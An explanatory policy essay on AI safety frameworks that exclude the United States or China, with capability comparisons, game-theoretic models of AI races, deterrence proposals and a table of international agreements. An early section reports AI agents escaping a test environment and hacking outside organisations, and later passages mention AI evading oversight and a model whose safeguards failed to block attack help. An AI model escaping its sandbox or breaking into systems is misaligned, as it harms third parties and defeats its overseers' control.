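# AI safety frameworks that exclude major powers, and the record of US-China AI talks

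## What would make an AI safety framework credible, and who are the major AI powers?

An AI safety framework is any set of shared rules, pledges or institutions meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Frameworks can be binding law or voluntary promises, and their members can be states, companies or a mix. They mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of these models, but most frameworks come from groups without one or both countries.

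On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland published. Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as The Jakarta Post reported in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The United States and China did not sign either. Theirs are the governments that could give a direct order to OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, or to DeepSeek, one of its Chinese rivals, so their absence raises the question of what the call can achieve.

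### Which risks are at issue

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the usual reason for wanting international rules, which is that the risks cross borders. The Straits Times, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, reported his remark alongside the incidents that had alarmed the signatories. In July OpenAI said that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. Two other American developers, Anthropic and Meta, disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests. These are accidents, and the most extreme case on the same scale is loss of control, where a system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it.

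Misuse is a separate worry, in which the model follows the instructions of a user who wants to break into a hospital's network or make a biological weapon. Another is military escalation, in which AI in weapons, intelligence or command systems could speed up a crisis or mislead a commander, leading two states into a war that neither planned.

Which countries a framework needs depends on the risk it addresses. To prevent accidents with frontier models, it has to cover the few companies that train them. To prevent misuse, it must also cover anyone who releases a model nearly as capable. Rules against military escalation are of little use unless they cover the armed forces most likely to face each other.

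### Three tests of credibility

People who call an AI safety framework credible may mean any of three things. They may mean that its members can be expected to keep their promises even when doing so requires sacrifice (commitment), that it binds the actors who create the risk (coverage), or that outsiders have reason to accept its authority over matters that affect them (legitimacy).

A framework can have good coverage but weak commitment, or the reverse. In late September 2026 President Trump unveiled a voluntary accord with the heads of American technology companies, who pledged internal monitoring of their models, outside auditors and independent board oversight. The accord covers the American side well, but the commitment is weak. Trump himself called the pledges "morally binding", as quoted in an Indian Express opinion article, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, and courts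 do not enforce moral obligations. The European Union's AI law is binding, but the leading developers are elsewhere, and the law does not apply to models that they keep in-house or offer only outside Europe.

The same article recounts that in 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in computer security, including that states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed the norms, and two later UN groups reaffirmed them in 2021. Their coverage and legitimacy would be hard to improve on, but they remain voluntary, so a state that breaks one faces no penalty under them. By contrast, a pact between Washington and Beijing alone would cover almost every frontier developer and might hold if each side had some way to check that the other complied, but everyone else would have had no say in it.

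Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* that the September call is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency. The signatories have so far made very few commitments that they could break.

The absence of a major power most obviously reduces a framework's coverage, but it also weakens compliance and legitimacy. A member has less reason to keep a burdensome promise if a rival outside the framework benefits from its restraint. The Indian Express writer expects that a regime without Beijing would look like a Western club and invite a competing Chinese bloc of standards.

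### Where companies build frontier models

A major AI power is a state whose companies can build frontier AI or match it within months. In 2026 the only two are the United States and China, though they are not equally capable.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests for models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, though Epoch also credits Google DeepMind's models partly to Britain, despite Google's American ownership. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Epoch calculates the lag for each day as the time since the leading American model was last at about the same level as the best Chinese model or below it. The lag has ranged from four months to 14. It reached 14 because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023,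 until May 2024.

Epoch's data for this comparison stop in December 2025. A year later, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China's lag at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put it at about six and a half. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's average, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might widen to as much as nine months.

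Any estimate of how far a model trails the frontier depends heavily on the tests used. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on CAISI's three mathematics tests, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on a software-engineering test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI's estimate warrants some caution because the agency belongs to one of the two rival governments. Still, it deserves more trust than DeepSeek's, because CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have practised on.

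Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) summarises Stanford University's AI Index, which put the two countries' top models 2.7% apart and counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3%. These figures need not contradict a lag of half a year. In early 2026 Epoch AI measured a gap of eight points between two groups of models on its index, where the leaders scored in the 150s. That gap is about 5% of the leaders' score, but it is also roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

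The lag in months may understate the American lead, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese ones tend to publish quickly. ChinaTalk's writer adds about two months to the lead for this reason, a personal estimate. The lag is also a poor guide to how China would fare alone, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the US advantage in hardware should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. These numbers are rough because the evidence on distillation is thin.

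### Open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers release their best models as open-weight, meaning that they publish the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The strongest American models are closed, so customers can use them only through an interface that the developer controls.

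The eight points above are Epoch's measure of the gap between the best open-weight and the best closed models from January to May 2026. The open models lagged by four months on average. Epoch used a more lenient comparison for this figure than for the seven-month lag of Chinese models, so the two figures do not show that open models are ahead of China's. Under the lenient comparison, an open model has caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better. A stricter comparison gives a lag of six months. Epoch also warns that both versions may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best work.

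In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only computer attacks, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Open models from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched American models from February on 70 short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks against a company network it got only as far as a model from November 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI says the results should not be used to infer anything about other skills.

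The trend also may not continue. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in capability in April 2026, from two closed American models, and did not claim that open models would repeat them on schedule. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

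How these models spread matters to a safety framework at least as much as their exact rank. The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI stresses that publishing a model permanently removes these controls, because users can remove the safeguards and share copies that nobody can recall.

### Computing power

Training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and here the American lead is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, a ratio of roughly seven to one. ChinaTalk cites a ratio of 16 to one between the top American and the Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours applies that same ratio to the two countries as a whole, which is hard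 to reconcile with Epoch's estimate unless the gap has grown very recently.

The rest of the world has the remaining 18% or so, but builds few frontier models with it. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that as of August 2026 the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Ownership figures don't show who uses that power or where it is located. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, and a company may put its data centres abroad. The figures for China also omit smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Epoch's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s,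 a widely used Nvidia chip, had been smuggled into China through 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. Even so, smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap with the big American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

Computing power is also a poor proxy for capability. China has perhaps a seventh as much as the United States, but its best models are about half a year behind American ones.

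### Clubs, leakage and talks

A club, in this context, is a small group of states or companies that sets rules for itself and keeps some benefit for its members. The benefit has to be excludable, meaning the club can withhold it from outsiders. Advanced chips and access to a large market are excludable, but a safer world is not, because outsiders enjoy it too. Open-weight models limit what a club can offer, because access to its members' AI is a weak reward if a free model from elsewhere is nearly as good.

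They also make leakage easier. The term comes from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country may push steelmaking into a country without one, moving emissions rather than reducing them. With AI, a developer might train its next model where no rule applies, or customers might switch from a regulated model to an unregulated one. The Indian Express writer notes that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of rules for Western developers. The likely amount of leakage is disputed. ChinaTalk argues that slowing the American frontier would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to learn from.

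States that want to bring a rival into a framework, or just to reduce the danger between them, have to talk to it, and the kind of talks determines what they can achieve. Official talks, or track 1, are between governments, and only they can bind a government. On 20 September 2026, for example, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. Track 2 talks are between private experts, such as scientists and retired officials, who can propose ideas without committing anyone to them. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Outsiders learn about official talks mostly through readouts, the summaries that each government publishes for itself, and two readouts of the same meeting can differ.

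## Does managing AI risk require rivals to cooperate?

Talks between Washington and Beijing matter for AI safety only if neither government can deal with the danger alone. The usual argument is that neither can, because some harms from AI cross borders and a careful country can still suffer from a careless one. Restraint, whether slower development or more time spent on safety, also reduces a country's lead, so each side will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that both governments face this problem. If American companies slow down and China does not, the United States loses ground. If Beijing restrains its developers but suspects that American companies are secretly continuing, it has a strong incentive to defect.

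Each step needs qualifying. Many AI harms are domestic. If a bank uses a biased model to decide on loans, its own government can intervene without other countries' agreement. The argument depends on disasters like those Wagman lists, such as AI that copies itself and evades oversight, or AI that enables a biological attack. She thinks the two governments could agree to avoid these even if they agree on little else.

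It is also uncertain how much the United States would lose through restraint, since Chinese developers might slow down along with American ones, as ChinaTalk argued. Protecting a lead is worth great risk only if the winner gains a decisive advantage.

Some evidence suggests that restraint depends on what rivals do, at least among companies. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), interprets the exchange as a sign that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do. Neither man had to give anything up to say this, which limits its value as evidence.

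### A game with numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make the third step exact. Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The table shows one side's payoffs, and its right-hand half includes losses from disaster. The payoffs and losses are illustrative.

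| This side's choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races | Rival restrains itself, counting disaster | Rival races, counting disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Racing | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |

Without the disaster losses, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if it describes AI, promises of restraint are worthless, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

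Now suppose that racing makes a disaster more likely, and that a disaster hurts everyone. Each country loses 2 if only one side races and 2.5 if both do. Racing alone then yields 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0 − 2 = −2, slightly worse than the 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 it would get by racing too. Each country therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. Economists call this an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone, but both countries do much better under mutual restraint.

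A country's best choice then depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint has an expected payoff of 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2. Racing has an expected payoff of 2*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*), or 3.5*p* − 1.5. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, and restraint is better above that, so a country could be right to hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

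The threshold depends on the size of the losses. If the loss is only 1.2 when one side races and 1.5 when both do, the threshold rises to 7/9, so a government would need to be quite confident of its rival's restraint before holding back itself. If the loss is below 1 when one side races, the game can turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the two losses are 2 and 3.5, restraint is best even against a rival who races, because a second racer adds so much danger. These are the losses each government perceives, so evidence about the risk itself can matter as much as evidence about the rival.

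In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gains nothing from learning its rival's choice, because racing is the better option either way. In the assurance game, that information can be worth a lot. A country that sees a one in four chance of its rival holding back will race, with an expected payoff of −0.625. If it could learn the rival's choice before making its own, it would match that choice, raising its expected payoff by 0.25 to −0.375. In the cases where the rival held back, both would avoid a race that neither wanted.

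A promise alone cannot provide this assurance. Even a country set on racing gets 2 if its rival holds back and −1.5 if the rival races, so it would promise restraint too. Assurance therefore has to rest on something a cheat would find hard to fake, which is why proposals for restraint soon turn to verification. Verification need not be perfect. In this example, it only has to make each side more than one-third confident that the other will hold back.

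### Which game are the United States and China playing?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that rivals developing AI face a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so both countries cut it to the minimum. But this result follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster. The paper ranks relative capability above safety because it considers strategic defeat an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. Many officials may well think this way, though a few more serious accidents could change their minds.

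*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. In its example, the United States believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence even if the United States holds back, and considers Chinese military dominance as bad as a loss of control. The paper still concludes that the two countries are in an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. It also argues that states are unlikely to be able to change the payoffs by making commitments to each other when their survival is at stake, so they would instead have to build confidence that the other will hold back.

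Both papers treat the rivals as more or less interchangeable, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one country be ahead. In its model, each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. If both states think a catastrophe would be severe enough, both pause. If they think it would do little harm, both race, especially when neither is far ahead. For a range of perceived harm in between, each will pause if the other does, as in the assurance game.

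They also find a less familiar case, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This may be the most relevant case for a country with a lead of about half a year. Reassuring the leader would not help, because it is already holding back. The laggard would stop racing only if it feared a catastrophe more or expected to suffer less from coming second.

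Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived risk is rising and that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, though they concede that there currently seems to be little room for one. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They rely partly on American polling, which is weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe.

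*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a richer model, in which two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Each firm can change speed as it goes, choosing to race, pause or keep pace with safety research. When the more advanced firm's capabilities run ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

The result depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace permanently. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival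 that never does. Between the cutoffs, both a race and a safe pace are possible. In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Faster safety research makes a given system safer. It also lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But if safety is already far behind, the leader in this model races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

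Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms that maximise profit, and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. States have other aims, and no one can measure the hazard. Even so, I think these models consistently show what the dispute is about. People who think racing is inevitable and people who think restraint is possible often disagree less about strategy than about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

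### When more information makes a race more dangerous

An older model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), seems to count against openness. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

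A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose total safety.

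If everyone's capability is public, the leading team only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, again up to a maximum of 1, so it drops nearly all precautions when a rival is close behind.

Putting *μ* = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
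|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams have no information, because a team that cannot see that the race is close cannot react to it. Less enmity reduces the danger when teams have information, and more teams increase it. These patterns have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, and extra teams can reduce the danger when information is private and *μ* is high enough.

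This is not an argument against assurance, because the information in the model is about how strong each team is, whereas assurance is about what a rival is doing. The teams in the model also cannot make their restraint depend on anyone else's, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The newer models include such reactions, and in them openness about conduct usually helps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can hide its latest systems for a time. The longer it can hide them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. For hazards in the middle range (strictly, where the hazard can never rise above the upper cutoff), firms can sustain a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. That condition may be hard to meet, because American companies often keep their best AI systems in-house for months.

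Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. Faster detection can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only much faster detection restores it. With very little trust, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster.

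Rivals have more to gain from showing each other that they are holding back than from comparing their strength. But it would be hard to show restraint without also showing strength, since a record of how a company uses its chips would reveal something about both.

### Which risks can one country reduce alone?

The games above treat AI risk as a single thing, but a government can do far more about some risks than others. The economics of public goods offers a way to sort them. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the total was the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, while with a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts.

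In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied the distinction to problems between states. If one country can deflect an asteroid, everyone is safe, but polio can spread again from any country that hasn't eradicated it.

The release of open-weight models is close to a pure weakest-link problem. If one developer publishes a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, every other developer's precautions do little good, so a country cannot protect itself just by controlling its own developers.

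Accidents with frontier models are a milder case. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) uses the term "weaker-link" for goods that lie between the extremes. Suppose one developer has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe and another has a 90% chance. If the chances are independent, the world has an 89.1% chance of avoiding one. Making the safer developer perfect would raise that to only 90%, but bringing the riskier one up to 99% would raise it to about 98%. The riskier developer's safety therefore matters much more, although both contribute. Only developers near the frontier count here, so as few as two countries may have to cooperate.

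Military escalation does not fit either category well. A state can decide on its own to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons, but it cannot stop a rival's system from mistaking an exercise for an attack. Barrett devotes a separate chapter to mutual restraint, in which states agree on what they ought not to do, and limits on military AI seem to belong there.

Safety research is much closer to a best-shot good. One laboratory could discover a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publish it for everyone to use. The same is true of a vaccine or a patch for widely used software. A country can also reduce the harm it would suffer from an attack, for example by securing its hospitals' networks, whether or not other countries do.

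Hirshleifer found that weakest-link goods are the easiest to supply. A party that neglects such a good lowers the total for everyone, including itself, so it has little reason to free ride, whereas each party can hope that someone else will provide a best-shot good. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) tested this in the laboratory and found the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. This is modestly encouraging for AI, but a laboratory group shares an interest in the good, and a government that doubts the danger may not. There is also no point in being much more careful than the least careful party when only the minimum counts, so each party still needs assurance that the others will be careful.

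Countries can fund safety research, regulate their own companies and protect their own hospitals without their rivals' cooperation. They need that cooperation to prevent disasters that a careless developer abroad could cause and that local defences could not contain. Safety research does not remove this need altogether, because a published safety method helps only if the careless developer adopts it.

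### Keeping a lead and spending it

Many people who accept that the risk is serious still think the careful side should stay ahead. On this view, a comfortable lead lets a country slow down at the most dangerous moment, test its systems properly and publish what it learns, which it could not do with a rival close behind.

If close races are the dangerous ones, a policy that widens the gap could make everyone safer, including the country that falls behind. Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies that when information is public, doubling the leader's advantage doubles its level of safety, up to the maximum. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that racing dominates when rivals are nearly equal.

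A lead may allow only limited progress on safety. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development, a leader that pauses with a six-month lead can do only enough safety work to match three months of racing before its rival catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader lets its rival catch up because it expects both firms to hold back once they are level. Without that expectation, giving up the lead to work on safety only postpones the problem.

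A real lead might last longer if the follower slowed down as well. But the leader has to know when to stop and be willing to give up its advantage just when it looks most valuable. Efforts to preserve the lead may also increase enmity, which cancels part of the safety that a bigger lead would provide.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would not simply wait for the result of a proposed American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly on power. China would fear American control of the system if the project succeeded and a loss of control if it failed, so it would have a reason to attack in either case.

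### Deterring a rival instead of trusting it

AI safety researcher Hendrycks and his co-authors, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, think deterrence can restrain rival states that don't trust each other. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, no state bids for dominance through AI because each expects its rivals would sabotage the project.

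The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would find out what a project was doing, then insiders or hackers would quietly corrupt its data or spoil its training runs. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such projects are hard to protect. Building a large data centre underground might take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would not protect it from disloyal employees.

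Deterrence works even in the prisoner's dilemma, because it lowers the payoff for racing alone. In the example above, that payoff was 4, against 3 for mutual restraint. If sabotage had more than a one-in-four chance of leaving the racer with nothing, racing alone would be worth less than 3 on average, and neither side would have to believe the other's promises. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and no one could check compliance.

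*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence is promising but finds serious problems with it. Sabotage could lead to war, and it would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

The threat also depends on knowing when to carry it out. An attack on a harmless commercial data centre could start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent, and an attack that came too late would be useless. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no clear or final solution.

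*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence that may make trust between rivals unnecessary but still requires them to talk and to keep some agreements. States would make the stages of escalation clear to one another, agree not to fortify their data centres, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. The paper cites the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

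### Safety that pays for itself

A country needs no assurance from its rival to take precautions that serve its own interest, and there is a good case that some do. Customers will not pay for an AI agent that deletes their files, and a general has no use for a weapon that ignores orders. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, similarly responded to the model of Armstrong and colleagues that developers may need at least some kinds of safety to be effective in the real world.

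Armstrong and colleagues suggest that policy could help by steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage. In their model, this means raising *μ*. For two hostile teams that do not know their capabilities, total safety becomes the best choice once *μ* reaches 2, even without an agreement between them. A country could have a similar effect by finding and giving away a safety method that lets its rival be careful without losing as much speed.

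Self-interest can even justify a slower pace. Above the upper cutoff in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm gains by slowing down for a time while its rival keeps racing, because a disaster would end its own profits too. But the firms in that model count only their lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. A developer that risks $100 billion of its own money and several trillion dollars of other people's will spend much less on safety than society would want.

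Customers may also pay for the wrong kinds of safety. They notice everyday unreliability, so developers have a strong incentive to fix it. But a model that behaves well in ordinary use and fails disastrously once in ten years could sell as well as one that never fails, until the failure happens.

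## Which AI safety frameworks leave out the United States or China?

A country doesn't need an agreement with a rival to take precautions that leave it better off. To deal with the remaining risks, governments have produced more than a dozen declarations, treaties and joint bodies since 2023. The United States and China have both joined only four of the 15 in the table below. China alone is missing from seven, the United States alone from two, and both are missing from the other two.

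A country can be missing from a framework because nobody invited it or because it refused to join. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, wrote its rules for AI without China. China sent a delegation to a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul but declined to endorse the result. The table lists both as absences.

| Framework | Members | Major AI powers absent | Binding? | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
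| REAIM summit on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | None | No | A call to action and an expert commission |
| G7 Hiroshima process, October 2023 | The G7 and the EU | China | No | A code of conduct, and public reports from about 20 organisations |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | No | A recurring scientific report and further summits |
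| Political Declaration on military AI, November 2023 | Almost 60 countries | China | No | Working groups |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | No | A plan for a network of AI safety institutes |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Signatories include the US, Britain, Japan and the EU | China | Yes, for those that ratify | A treaty and a method for assessing risks |
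| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 countries | China | No | A "blueprint for action" |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | China | No | Joint tests of models |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, plus the EU and the African Union | United States | No | Funding for public-interest AI |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN member states | None, but the US voted against the panel's membership | No | A 40-member panel and its first thematic brief |
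| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026, ten of them on the San Francisco Declaration | China | No | Supply-chain projects and plans for working groups |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 countries | United States and China | No | A list of principles |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Almost 90 countries and organisations | None | No | Voluntary initiatives |
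| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 signatories | United States | Yes, for those that ratify | China's ratification |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the Commission president | United States and China | No | A proposal for an international institution |

### The AI summits

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some politicians in the governing party. King Charles thanked the participants for laying the foundations of a "lasting consensus" on AI safety, according to a UK government press release. Computer Weekly lists China among the signatories of the summit's declaration.

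The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its signatories, including China, agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers on a plan to test new models before release.

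Six months later, at the summit in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed a declaration promising more cooperation on safety research. In the text, published by the UK government, they also undertook to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that Beijing would have found hard to accept. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign its statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported. Its supporters agreed to work out the point at which a model's risks would become severe without further safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

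The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. Its statement was mainly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable, with little on catastrophic risks. China signed it, but the United States did not, and Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused to sign, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

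The Paris statement contained no strict safety rules, so the United States was not rejecting such rules when it declined to sign. The new American administration objected to the general direction of international AI governance, and Britain objected partly because it considered the text too weak.

The United States and China both signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which supported secure and trustworthy AI but relied on voluntary measures. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American signature therefore suggests that the declaration did not amount to governance.

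The most durable result of the Bletchley summit is probably the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report does not recommend policies. Experts nominated by the United States and China advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. China backed the second edition a year later, but the United States declined to.

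### Rules among allies

The G7's Hiroshima process, named after the Japanese city where the group's leaders met in 2023, has always been a project of the United States and its allies. In October of that year, the members agreed on a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers who choose to follow the code are expected to assess risks before and after release, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

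In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began publishing developers' answers to a common questionnaire about the code. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. Outsiders can use the answers to compare what companies say about their safety work, but nobody audits them. A wider "friends group" of about 50 countries supports the process, but China is still not a member.

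The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The United States, under President Biden, signed on the first day, as did Britain and the EU. A country must also ratify the treaty before it is bound by it. China did not take part in the negotiations.

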